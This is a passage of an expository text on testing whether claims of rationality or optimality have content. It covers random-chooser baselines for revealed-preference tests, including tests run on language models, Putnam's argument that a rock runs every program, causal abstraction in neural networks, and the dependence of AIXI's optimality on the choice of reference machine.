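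Bronars proposed three kinds of random chooser. The first picks uniformly along the budget line and has become the standard. The second draws spending shares that average to equal spending on each good, and the third draws shares centered on what real consumers spent. Andreoni and colleagues applied all three to an experiment on sharing money with another person and one on gambles. In the sharing experiment, 91 percent of subjects satisfied GARP, against 56 percent in the gambling experiment. The first kind of random chooser passed 25 percent of the time for sharing and 9 percent for gambles, so Selten's measure is 0.66 for sharing and 0.47 for gambles. The third kind passed 56 and 14 percent of the time, so the measure is 0.35 for sharing and 0.42 for gambles. Utility maximization therefore did better in the sharing experiment under the first baseline, but better in the gambling experiment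 under the third.

Researchers can also build artificial subjects by drawing each choice from those that real subjects made with the same budget. Suppose half of the shoppers love pears and always buy mostly pears, and the other half always buy mostly apples. None of them violates the weak axiom. But a quarter of the artificial shoppers do, because they receive a pear lover's choice from the trip when pears were expensive and an apple lover's choice from the trip when apples were expensive. If everyone instead buys mostly the cheaper fruit, the artificial shoppers do too, and none of them violates the axiom. For a similar pair of budgets, Andreoni and colleagues show that the power is 25 percent in the first case and zero in the second, whereas uniform choice gives about 12 percent in both.

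This method draws each choice separately, so it ignores the fact that someone who buys pears on one trip is likely to buy them on the next. Andreoni and colleagues therefore also draw preferentially from subjects who made similar choices elsewhere. However, if the required similarity is too strict, the artificial subjects become the real ones, and the "power" is just the failure rate already in the data. There is no known rule for choosing the right degree of similarity.

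Hjertstrand (2021), in *Power Against Random Expenditure Allocation for Revealed Preference Tests*, calculates the tests' power against consumers who randomize only a fraction of their spending. With the two fruits, a shopper who spends half of the money on whichever is cheaper and allocates the rest at random never fails the test, because a violation requires spending at least two thirds on the more expensive fruit both times.

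A baseline of uniform random choices measures how much of the possible behavior a theory excludes, which is its content, although the answer depends on how one measures the possibilities. A baseline drawn from subjects' real choices measures the chance that an experiment would detect people who behave like its subjects on average but have no stable preferences. An experimenter needs to know the second, which can be zero even when the first is large. Reporting several baselines is safer than choosing one. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2019), which used ten budgets for each type of problem, reports that between 23 and 68 percent of random choosers satisfied GARP, depending on how the simulation generated their choices. The same random choices almost always violated subjective expected utility, in which people weight outcomes by their own probabilities, so the uncertainty about GARP's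 power matters much less for that stronger theory.

Researchers often allow small violations, which lowers the test's power. Afriat's efficiency index is 1 for a record that satisfies GARP. An index of 0.95 means, roughly, that the contradictions disappear if we count a bundle as affordable only when it costs less than 95 percent of what the shopper spent. In the sharing experiment, accepting any index of 0.95 or higher raises the subjects' pass rate from 91 to 98 percent, but uniformly random choosers' pass rate rises from 25 to 41 percent, so Selten's measure falls from 0.66 to 0.57.

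### Random consumers and random traders

Random choosers can also produce market-wide patterns that look like the result of rational choice, such as people buying less of a good when its price rises. In 1962 Gary Becker showed that utility maximization isn't needed to explain this pattern. *Tests of Competing Theories of Consumer Choice and the Representative Consumer Hypothesis* (1987) calls Becker's model the most prominent example of downward-sloping demand as a by-product of some other process.

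Suppose each consumer has 12 dollars to divide between bread and other goods, and picks a point uniformly at random on the budget line. On average they spend half their money on bread, so they buy six loaves at 1 dollar a loaf and three at 2 dollars. A quarter of them buy more bread at the higher price, but in a large group these differences average out. Total demand halves when the price doubles, because the higher price removes the largest quantities of bread from everyone's options. A downward-sloping market demand curve is therefore no evidence that the consumers behind it are rational.

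Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, made a similar comparison for market efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that traders achieve. Six buyers and six sellers traded in a double auction, calling out prices until a bid met an offer. In some markets the traders were graduate business students, and in others they were programs that named random prices. In one version of the programs, a buyer's random bid could not exceed the item's value to that buyer, and a seller's random offer could not fall below cost. Preventing losses in this way was enough to bring efficiency close to 100 percent.

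A market with four traders shows why the constraint helps. Suppose one buyer values an item at 10 dollars and another at 6, while one seller has a cost of 2 dollars and another a cost of 8. The largest possible gain is 8 dollars, when the first buyer trades with the first seller and the others stay out. If all four trade, the gain is only 6 dollars, whoever trades with whom. Once the best pair has traded, the constraint prevents the other two from reducing the gain, because the second seller's cost is higher than the second buyer's value.

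Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of this kind of auction comes largely from its structure and does not depend on the traders' motives, intelligence or learning. Ladley, in a review of such models, describes the market as creating rationality at the level of the system. The traders were not fully random, though, since they never traded at a loss, which is sensible behavior. The result also depended on a rule that every trade canceled all other bids and offers, so the programs had to draw new prices each time. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes this rule and finds that the ban on trading at a loss is no longer enough to make the market efficient. Learning then improves efficiency sharply, whereas with the rule it slightly reduces it. An efficient market is therefore evidence of skilled traders only if random traders would have done worse under the same rules.

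### Testing language models

Researchers have also given budget problems to language models. An early study, *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), had GPT-3.5 divide budgets between two goods in decisions about risk, time, other people and food. GPT-3.5's average efficiency index was above 0.997 in all four. Subtracting the average index of random choosers left scores of 0.27 to 0.28 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.27 for human subjects, so random choosers must have averaged about 0.72. Since the index can't exceed 1, the highest possible score was about 0.28, and the test could barely distinguish GPT-3.5 from a more consistent chooser.

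*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) used the same index with 25 decisions, and simulated 100 random agents to check the test's power. Qwen was more consistent than human subjects in decisions about other people, while Llama was less consistent than humans in decisions about risk.

These baselines show that the models weren't choosing at random, but many simple rules would pass too. A program that always spends half the money on each good has a perfect index of 1, because it behaves as if it maximized the product of the two quantities. A lookup table could store the same answers. So a high index doesn't show that a model weighs the goods against each other, and a fixed rule like this is a useful second baseline.

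The tests could also be harder. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that the 2023 study used only two goods and relatively few budgets, and that richer tests are much easier to run on language models than on people. It also cites a 2025 study by Wen in which assigning models a role, such as economist or biotechnology expert, substantially reduced their compliance with GARP. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says such tests are useful because they turn vague claims about alignment into claims that could be false, but warns that the results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the domain. It also questions whether a theory of consumers applies to language models, since the theory is about one agent choosing within explicit budgets, whereas these tests treat the prompt as the budget and the generated text as the purchase.

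*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, without a budget. The outcomes came from a set of 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot". The paper then looked for cycles of preference among triples of outcomes. Cycles became rarer as models grew, and made up less than 1 percent of the sampled triples for the largest ones. If a fair coin decided each of the three choices in a triple, two of the eight possible results would be cycles, so a random chooser would produce cycles in 25 percent of triples.

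But a program that always prefers the outcome that comes first in the alphabet would produce no cycles. If the experimenter always listed each pair alphabetically, a model that always answered "A", the first option, would also appear to have a complete and perfectly consistent ranking of all 500 outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues guard against this by asking each question in both orders and combining the answers, so that such a model appears indifferent.

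*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) starts from a mathematical equivalence. When a model must answer with a single token, its choice probabilities have exactly the form of a standard economic model of noisy utility maximization, with the network's internal scores for the possible answers as utilities. This is also true of a network with random weights, so the equivalence alone rules nothing out. The claim that choices are rational gains content when the utilities must satisfy further conditions. The study tests six, including transitivity and whether adding an option changes the relative appeal of the others. The models' choices were much more coherent about economic content than they were stable when economically irrelevant features of the question changed. Counting each version of a question as a different set of outcomes could make the choices consistent again,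 but the consistency would then come from the regrouping, as it did with the night watchman's two rooms.

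## The claim that a physical system runs a given program

Regrouping affects claims about programs even more drastically, because it can make a rock count as running almost any program. Many cognitive scientists and AI researchers hold that having a mind consists in running the right program, so anything that runs it has a mind. The philosopher Hilary Putnam once held a view of this kind but turned against it in *Representation and Reality* (1988), which has an appendix with a theorem about how easily physical systems run programs.

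### Putnam's theorem

Putnam's theorem is about finite automata, which have a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. A simple one has two states, A and B, and alternates between them. Putnam starts with automata that have no inputs or outputs. He concludes that every ordinary open system, meaning one that outside influences such as light and gravity can reach, realizes every one of these automata for as many steps as one likes.

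The proof uses a common account of what it means to run a program, which *Computation in Context* (2024) sets out. There must be a mapping from the system's physical states to the automaton's states such that, if the automaton goes from A to B, the system goes from any state mapped to A into a state mapped to B.

Suppose we want to show that a rock runs an automaton that goes through the states A, B, A, B over four minutes. Radiation and gravity from the rock's surroundings keep changing it slightly, so its exact physical state never repeats. It therefore passes through four different states, r1, r2, r3 and r4, one per minute. If we label r1 and r3 "A", and r2 and r4 "B", the rock has gone through A, B, A, B. For an automaton that goes from A to B and stays there, we would label r1 "A" and the other three "B".

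We choose the labels after the rock has gone through its states, and because the four states differ, no label can conflict with another. If the rock had returned to r1 in the fourth minute, the sequence A, B, A, B would have been impossible, since r1 would have needed both labels. So the proof uses only the fact that the rock doesn't repeat a state. A claim with a mapping fixed beforehand, such as "A means warmer than 20 degrees and B means cooler", could easily have been false.

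John Searle argued in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990) that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor, because some pattern of its molecules' movements had the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would run any program, including any that the brain runs. Searle offered no detailed proof, and thought that a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall. His deeper objection, which a tighter definition would not answer, was that a physical state is computational only because an observer assigns it that role, whereas an object has mass regardless of any observer.

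### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman found the same weakness in a theory of knowledge sixty years before Putnam. Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know only the structure of the parts of the world we don't perceive. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, took this to mean we know only that some relation connects unperceived events in a certain pattern. But some relation connects the things in any collection in that pattern, provided there are the right number of them.

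Newman's illustrations use people and their acquaintances. Four people form six pairs, and each pair may or may not be acquainted, so there are 64 possible patterns. In only three of these do the acquaintances form a ring, with each person knowing exactly two others. The claim that acquaintance connects these four people in a ring therefore excludes 61 patterns. The claim that some relation connects them in a ring excludes none, because we can always define a relation that holds between just the four pairs needed. It requires only that there are enough people to make the ring.

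Newman argues that even if a list of pairs isn't a real relation, we can usually find a genuine relation with the desired pattern once the things have names, though it may be as trivial as "has a name from a different alphabet". Requiring an important relation doesn't help either, because on Russell's theory we don't know enough about the relations to compare their importance. Newman concludes that we must know directly what the relation is.

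Philosophers still disagree about how much this proves against Russell. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings. On one, we know only how many objects there are. On the other, we know how the relations are structured but not which objects they connect, which is far from trivial. *Is structure not enough?* (2003) argues that Newman never showed that structural claims are uninformative. Neither reply shows that a bare statement that some relation exists has content.

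Putnam's theorem has the same form, with a mapping in place of the relation. This suggests a version of the relabeling test for any claim that begins "there is a mapping such that...". We check whether every system has such a mapping. If every system does, the claim is empty until someone restricts the mappings.

### What the system would have done

Chalmers (1996) objects in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that Putnam's rock merely reproduces one run. A system runs a program only if it *would* also make the right transitions in other circumstances. The rock fails in two ways. A slight change in its surroundings might have sent it from r1 to a state without a label. If the automaton also has states C and D that alternate with each other, nothing in the rock corresponds to them, so nothing ensures that the rock would go from C to D.

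Chalmers then shows that a simple system can meet the demand that every transition be reliable, including those that never occur. Suppose the system contains a clock, meaning a part that goes through a fixed sequence whatever happens around it, and a dial, meaning a part that stays in whichever position someone sets. With the dial at 1, we label the successive clock readings A, B, A, B. With the dial at 2, we label them C, D, C, D. The transitions between C and D are then reliable even if the dial always stays at 1. Labels can be assigned in this way for any automaton that takes no input, so any system with a clock and a dial runs all such automata. Chalmers thinks that most physical systems probably contain both, since radioactive decay might serve as a clock and marks on a rock as a dial. He attributes the result to the simplicity of these automata, which can only follow a single path from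 each starting state.

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) replies with a weaker result, that every open system reproduces the trace of an automaton's run over a limited time. Whether a trace is enough for a mind depends on whether unrealized possibilities can matter to experience. Tim Maudlin, whom Chalmers cites, asked whether blocking a connection that isn't used in the current run could change what a system experiences. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) also argues that if any system can implement any computation over a finite period, and computation alone determines consciousness, then rocks, clouds, rivers and the economy can be conscious. Even if these arguments succeed against computational theories of consciousness, they don't give the trace claim any content. A videotape of a chess game goes through the same positions as the game, but it would not respond to a different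 move.

### Inputs and outputs

Putnam accepts that his result doesn't extend to every system once automata have inputs and outputs, because a rock doesn't give the right responses. He argues instead that any system with the right responses runs the automaton. If he is right, saying that a system runs a given program adds nothing to a description of its outward behavior.

This argument also covers only the inputs that the system actually received, and Chalmers again repairs it, by requiring the system to have a dial and a memory that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. In his example, two machines output 0 whatever number they receive, but one of them first checks whether the number is prime. Suppose we give the simpler machine a dial and a list of all the numbers it has received. We can then label its state "found a prime" when the last number on the list is 7,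 and "found no prime" when it is 8. Labels assigned this way are right for every number anyone might enter, so the simpler machine counts as testing for primes. Chalmers calls this result counterintuitive but sees no way to avoid it for automata of this kind.

Requiring a system to match the program's inputs and outputs lets the claim pass the rock test but not the lookup-table test. A giant table with an answer for every series of inputs also records those inputs, so it may count as running every program with the same behavior. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) also uses outputs to exclude walls. Its measure depends on how many independent outputs a system gives in response to distinct inputs. Relabeling a wall's states afterward doesn't create any such outputs, so the wall scores about zero.

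### Independent parts

Chalmers's main proposal concerns what happens inside the system, which it describes using a combinatorial state automaton. Each state of the automaton is a list of values, and a rule gives each new value in terms of the old ones. A physical system runs the automaton only if each item in the list corresponds to a separate region of the system and every combination of values would lead to the right next combination.

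A small example shows how much this restricts the labels. Suppose a box has two switches, each up or down, and resets them every second by a fixed rule. The switches have four combined positions, and a rule can send each position to any of the four, so 256 rules are possible. The program, called "swap", exchanges two bits, so it turns 01 into 10 and 10 into 01 and leaves 00 and 11 unchanged.

| Labels we may choose freely | Rules that count as running "swap" |
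|---|---|
| None (up is 1 and down is 0) | 1 |
| Those of each switch separately | 2 |
| Those of the four combined positions | 6 |
| Those of the combined positions, to match a single observed step | 256 |

If each switch can have its own labels, one more rule counts as "swap", the one in which each switch takes the opposite of the other's position. We get "swap" by letting up mean 1 on one switch and 0 on the other. If we can label the combined positions, any rule that exchanges two of them and leaves the other two alone also counts. If we only have to match one step, every rule counts, because we can call the position 00 if the switches don't move, and otherwise call the old position 01 and the new one 10.

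The difference grows quickly with the number of parts. Ten switches have 1,024 combined positions, and the number of ways to label those positions has 2,640 digits. If each switch must stand for one bit, there are only about 3.7 billion ways to label them.

Chalmers concedes that some false implementations remain. Each part of a system could record the previous state of every part, which would give us enough distinct states to label as we like. A system with three parts would triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10^47 times larger after 100 steps. No realistic system could do this, but Chalmers thinks a correct definition should exclude even unrealistic systems. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but leaves open how to define such a mechanism.

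He also worries that requiring separate regions excludes too much, since a computer with virtual memory moves its values from place to place. But some such requirement is necessary. Without it, "the first bit is 1" could mean "the box is in one of these two combined positions", and dividing the state into parts would place no restriction on the system.

One system can also run several programs. Searle mentions logic gates that use 4 and 7 volts. Suppose a gate outputs 7 volts only when both inputs are at 7. If 7 volts means 1, the gate computes "and", but if 4 volts means 1, it computes "or". Chalmers accepts this but sees no threat in it, because only a small fraction of systems run any given complex program. Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, argues that the repaired theories still allow one system to run different complex automata at the same time. If running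 the right automaton is enough for a mind, such a system might have several different minds. The claim that a system runs a given program can thus have content without implying that the system runs only that program.

### Causal groupings

Chalmers doubted in 1996 that anyone could draw an objective line between natural physical states and seemingly unnatural ones such as "r1 or r3". Several recent proposals try to draw it using the system's own causal relations. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) requires robust physical states whose transitions the physics preserves, so a rock doesn't compute its trajectory merely by falling. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) accepts labels only for variables that the system itself updates when someone intervenes on them. Its companion, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026), grants that any scientific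 account still requires a choice of variables and boundaries.

Neural networks are a good place to test the claim that a physical system runs a given program, because researchers can change anything inside them. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define running an algorithm in terms of such changes. There must be a map from the network's internal activity to the algorithm's variables under which changing the activity has the same effect as making the corresponding change to the variables. This is much stricter than requiring the network's activity to match a single run of the algorithm.

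However, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task, under fairly mild conditions. One condition is that no layer of the network loses information about the input. This works much like Chalmers's input memory, because a sufficiently complicated map can then compute any variable in the algorithm. Another is that each layer can produce every output, so the map can always select an internal state that leads to the algorithm's answer. Under these conditions, as in Putnam's argument about inputs and outputs, any system that behaves correctly counts as running the program.

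Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm first determines the order of the names. To test a map, they replaced part of the network's activity with activity from another sentence and checked whether the answer changed as it would under the algorithm. With complicated maps, it did so 100 percent of the time even in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the space of activity, came close to 100 percent only in the fully trained model.

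Restricting the maps to linear ones gave the claim content in this case because it excluded random networks. But it may also exclude algorithms that networks actually run, because some networks store information nonlinearly. The result for unrestricted maps shows only that a map exists, and finding it can be hard. In a task about whether pairs of objects match, one proposed algorithm copied the first object into a separate variable. Even the complicated maps scored only about 50 percent for this algorithm, probably because they weren't complicated enough.

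Geiger and colleagues respond by keeping their definition but requiring more of explanations. Even a contrived map allows someone to control the network in principle, but a good explanation should also predict what the system does in new situations. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation, and does so by first comparing the items within each pair. The child should then also succeed when arrows replace the faces. A map fitted to the original pictures may not predict this.

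### Limits on the mapping's complexity

The idle machine that "tests for primes" suggests another repair. The machine never does any arithmetic, and whoever writes the labels has to find out which numbers are prime. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, describe a common, usually unstated rule that no significant computation may hide in the mapping. In their framework, we encode the program's starting state y as a physical state, let the physics run, and decode the result:

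decode(physics(encode(y))) = program(y)

If the encoding already computes the answer, the physical system only has to stay unchanged, as a rock does. Wolpert and Korbel propose limiting the time or memory a computer would need for encoding and decoding. A typical limit is polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

This limit counts against the claim that Putnam's rock runs a long program, since the only general way to find the right labels is to run the program. But the idle machine would still pass, because computers can test whether a number is prime in polynomial time. A stricter limit may exclude legitimate cases, and Wolpert and Korbel note that for programs that need more than polynomial time, one might want to allow equally powerful mappings. The complexity of a mapping also depends on the language we describe it in, and the same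 problem arises with the reference machines of ideal learning agents.

### Fixing the mapping first

Engineers choose the mapping between a laptop's physical states and the program's states before the laptop runs, so its output can show that it is broken. Wolpert and Korbel contrast such machines with brains, cells and insect colonies, for which a scientist has to infer or impose the mapping. Trained neural networks fall in between, because their makers decide what the inputs and outputs mean but not what the internal activity means.

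A claim that a system implements an agent usually depends on an inferred mapping from physical states to beliefs, goals and plans. If we may choose the mapping after seeing what the system does, a rock can implement a planner as easily as it can run a program that alternates between states A and B. The claim becomes testable if we use some observations to choose the mapping and then check it on others, or at least state in advance which mappings we will allow. The same precaution applies when we use an interpretation map to attribute beliefs to a regulator.

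Suppose a lamp is on in the first minute and off in the second, and we label "on" A and "off" B. These labels cover both of the lamp's possible states, so the claim that it alternates between A and B could fail in any later minute. A lamp with an equal chance of being on or off each minute would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the claim for the next ten minutes. But the mapping that fitted the rock's first four minutes makes no prediction about the fifth, because the rock's fifth state has no label yet.

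## The claim that an ideal learning agent is optimal

A reinforcement learning agent acts in an environment whose rules it doesn't know, and receives an observation and a reward after each action. Most theories of such agents assume that the environment has a convenient structure, such as a fixed set of states that the agent keeps revisiting. In 2000, Marcus Hutter described an agent called AIXI that assumes only that a computer program could simulate the environment. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but many researchers treat it as a theoretical ideal, partly because Hutter proved that it is optimal in several senses. It turned out that every policy is optimal in one of these senses, and that optimality in another depends on the choice of programming language.

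### How AIXI chooses

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and later rewards count for less. The value V(π, ν) is the total reward that policy π can expect in environment ν, scaled so that it also lies between 0 and 1. AIXI gives simpler environments more weight:

w(ν) = 2^−K(ν)

Here K(ν), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. An environment with a 10-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit program. AIXI is the policy that maximizes the weighted average of V over all computable environments. As it acts, it uses Bayes' rule to shift weight toward the environments that made its observations likely.

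*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the precise sense that no agent has a higher expected reward under these weights, although other agents do better in particular environments. This optimality claim nearly restates the definition of AIXI as whichever policy maximizes this expected reward.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, a property defined without the weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. A policy that beat AIXI in this way would have a higher weighted average, which is impossible because AIXI maximizes that average. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* calls Pareto optimality a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal.

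*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Two environments are enough to see why. In one, going Left at the first step earns a reward of 1 forever and going Right earns 0 forever. In the other, the rewards are swapped.

| Policy | Value where Left pays | Value where Right pays |
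|---|---|---|
| A rock that "always goes Left" | 1 | 0 |
| Always go Right | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A policy that goes Left first with probability p has value p in one environment and 1 − p in the other, so raising one value lowers the other. Every policy, including the rock, is therefore Pareto optimal within this pair of environments.

The full proof must also cover policies that differ from the rock only later. Suppose a rival does at least as well as the rock in every environment and better in one. To do better, it must at some point act differently from the rock after a history that both could have produced. Say both go Left 99 times, and the rival then goes Right. We can write a program for an environment that gives no reward for the first 99 steps, then a reward of 1 per step forever if the hundredth action is Left and 0 if it is Right. The rock does better than the rival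 in that environment, which contradicts the assumption.

The same argument works for any policy against any rival. The environment's program needs to store only one finite history and one action, so the environment is computable even if the policy isn't. Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments". Like Shah's utility function, they reward a system for doing what it would do anyway.

Pareto optimality therefore fails the rock, lookup-table and thermostat tests. It also fails the random-policy test, since Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extends the proof to policies that randomize. The claim is empty because the class of environments is so broad. If the class contained only the environment where going Left is rewarded, Pareto optimality would exclude every policy that might go Right first. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still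 lists Pareto optimality among AIXI's "nice optimality results".

### An intelligence score that depends on the machine

Shane Legg and Hutter turned AIXI's weighted average into a measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). A policy's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(ν) V(π, ν)

where the sum runs over all computable environments. The formula is meant to capture an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because it does well in only one fairly complex environment. A program that records which action has paid best after each observation scores higher, because many environments have some pattern that it can exploit.

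Once K is fixed, the claim that a policy achieves the highest possible score has a lot of content because it excludes every policy a computer can run. But the claim that a policy scores close to the maximum fails the lookup-table test. If each step counts half as much as the one before, the first ten steps account for all but 1/1,024 of the total weight. A table that stores AIXI's actions for those ten steps therefore scores within 0.001 of AIXI.

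The larger problem is that K depends on the reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs. Changing the machine relabels the programs, much as one can relabel a rock's physical states, so an environment that needed a long program may now need only a short one. *Universal Intelligence* argues that this hardly matters, because any universal machine can simulate any other using a fixed translation program. Switching machines therefore adds at most a constant number of bits to K, and the constant is small for reasonable machines.

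But a few bits can change the weights a great deal. From an ordinary machine, we can build a second one that first reads ten bits. If all ten are 1s, it runs the rest of the program as the ordinary machine would. Otherwise, it simulates the environment that rewards Left. The second machine is still universal, because it can run any of the ordinary machine's programs with ten 1s added to the front.

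Another standard way to define the weights is to feed the machine random bits. The environment that rewards Left then gets at least 1,023/1,024 of the weight, so the rock scores above 0.999 and any policy that goes Right first scores below 0.001. If the ten-bit trick favors the environment that rewards Right, the scores are reversed.

Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy, including "do nothing", some machine puts that policy's score as close as we like to the maximum. They also prove that an AIXI that uses one machine can score close to the minimum on another. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), by Bill Hibbard, had already pointed out that the right machine can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on any single environment we choose.

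### The dogmatic prior

The choice of machine also affects what AIXI does, and experience may never correct a bad choice. Leike and Hutter show this with a "dogmatic prior", a set of weights that keeps AIXI following an arbitrary computable policy. They add an environment that behaves like the ordinary weighted mixture as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from it.

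Suppose this environment has 100 times the weight of the ordinary mixture. Both predict the same observations as long as AIXI follows the policy, so the evidence never changes this ratio. AIXI remains about 99 percent certain that any departure would end all rewards, so it expects a reward of at most about 0.0099 from departing. It therefore keeps following the policy as long as it expects a reward of more than 0.01 from doing so.

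The policy can be quite bad. In a game that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly guessed binary digit, a policy that gets only every third digit right averages 1/3 per step, while random guessing averages 1/2. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior would keep averaging 1/3. If AIXI considered only the next reward, it would learn to guess correctly, because the possible loss of later rewards wouldn't affect its choices.

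If AIXI has a finite lifetime, another choice of machine makes every policy optimal. Each program on this machine begins with bits that determine, for every step of that lifetime, whether to swap the agent's two actions. Since every pattern of swaps is equally likely, neither action is better on average.

A pure predictor that uses the same weights receives the right answer after every guess, so changing the machine adds only a bounded number of mistakes. AIXI receives only the results of the actions it takes, so it may never learn that a different action would have led to more reward. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of machine.

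### Looking for a natural machine

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the dogmatic machine is unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural" with which to exclude it. Requiring that the chosen machine and some standard machine each need only a short program to simulate the other leaves open which machine is the standard, and it doesn't exclude much. With the threshold of 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs at most seven more bits to run an ordinary program. The program that simulates the dogmatic machine on the standard one can also be short, because its length depends mainly on the length of the program for the policy, which is short for "always go Left".

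Another criterion, which Hibbard mentions, is to choose the universal machine with the fewest states. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) observes that choosing a machine amounts to choosing how to encode programs, and that it is easier to argue that an encoding is natural than that a machine is. Markus Müller looked for a stable distribution over machines, based on how easily they simulate each other, and found that none exists. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a partial answer, that a class of natural machines must not allow arbitrary weights.

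Symmetry is a more concrete requirement. Leike and Hutter, following Legg and Veness's *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), note that a symmetric choice of weights can give random behavior a score of exactly 1/2. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) proves that certain symmetries in Kolmogorov complexity lead to symmetric scores.

Suppose that the environments' weights sum to 1, and that replacing every reward r with 1 − r never changes an environment's weight. A rock ignores its rewards, so its values in an environment and in the reversed version add up to 1. Its score is therefore 1/2, so no machine that produces weights with this symmetry can put it near the top or the bottom.

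However, symmetry doesn't determine how agents that respond to rewards rank. Suppose one agent repeats its last action after a reward of 1 and switches after a 0, while a second agent does the opposite. If the same action is always rewarded, the first agent gets 1 at every step after the first, whichever action that is. If the rewarded action alternates, the second agent gets 1 at every step after the first. A symmetric machine can give most of the weight to either kind of environment, so it can rank either agent far above the other.

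Some critics object to any weighting by simplicity. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance in many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the weights.

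Another defense of theories like this is to accept only the claims that hold for every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) does this for prediction, where many useful theorems meet that standard. For AIXI, this approach would keep Pareto optimality, which rules out no policy, and discard the intelligence score. It would also keep the result that AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy, though an agent can accurately predict the value of a bad policy.

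### Learning to act optimally

Asymptotic optimality is a demanding standard that doesn't depend on the weights. It requires that, in every environment in the class, the gap between the best possible value from the agent's current position and the value of the agent's policy converges to zero. Several versions of the standard exist, which differ in how the gap must converge.

| Version | How the gap must go to zero | An agent that meets it |
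|---|---|---|
| Strong | With probability 1 | Inq, if it doesn't become ever more farsighted |
| In the mean | On average over possible histories | Thompson sampling |
| Weak | On average over time, with probability 1 | BayesExp, if its planning horizon grows slowly enough |

The rock fails all three. If Right gives a reward of 1 and Left gives 0 at every step, the rock's gap is always 1, while a coin-tosser's gap is 1/2 on average.

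AIXI fails them too, although Hutter had conjectured that it would meet the weak version. Laurent Orseau proved this with environments like one where going Left gives a reward of 1/2, while going Right leads down a long corridor that gives no reward and returns to the start. AIXI eventually stops trying the corridor, because exploring it again isn't worth the lost reward. If the corridor later starts leading to a reward of 1 forever, AIXI never goes back to collect it, and its gap stays at 1/2. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

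Thompson sampling avoids this by picking an environment at random according to its current weights, acting optimally for that environment for a while, and then picking again. As long as it hasn't ruled out that the corridor now leads to reward, it has some chance of picking an environment where the corridor does and going to look. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that its gap goes to zero in the mean but that it does not meet the strong version.

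Leike and Hutter listed the strong version as impossible in 2015, but the proof they cited covers only policies that don't randomize. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) showed that an agent called Inq meets the strong version. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. Its chance of exploring goes to zero, but slowly enough for it to learn what it needs.

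Asymptotic optimality in all computable environments excludes every computable agent, as Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). If the agent is a program that doesn't randomize, an environment can run a copy of it and give a reward of 1 only for actions the copy doesn't choose. Thompson sampling over all computable environments is therefore also an ideal that no computer could carry out exactly.

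### Traps

Asymptotic optimality compares an agent only with what is still possible from its current position. In the environment where Right pays, the rock goes Left first and earns nothing after that. Every action is then equally bad, so the rock counts as acting optimally. Regret includes the lost rewards, because it is the difference between what the agent earns and what the best policy for that environment would have earned. Every policy's regret grows in proportion to time in at least one of these two environments. Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling's average regret per step goes to zero if the agent can recover from its mistakes and the discounting meets some mild conditions.

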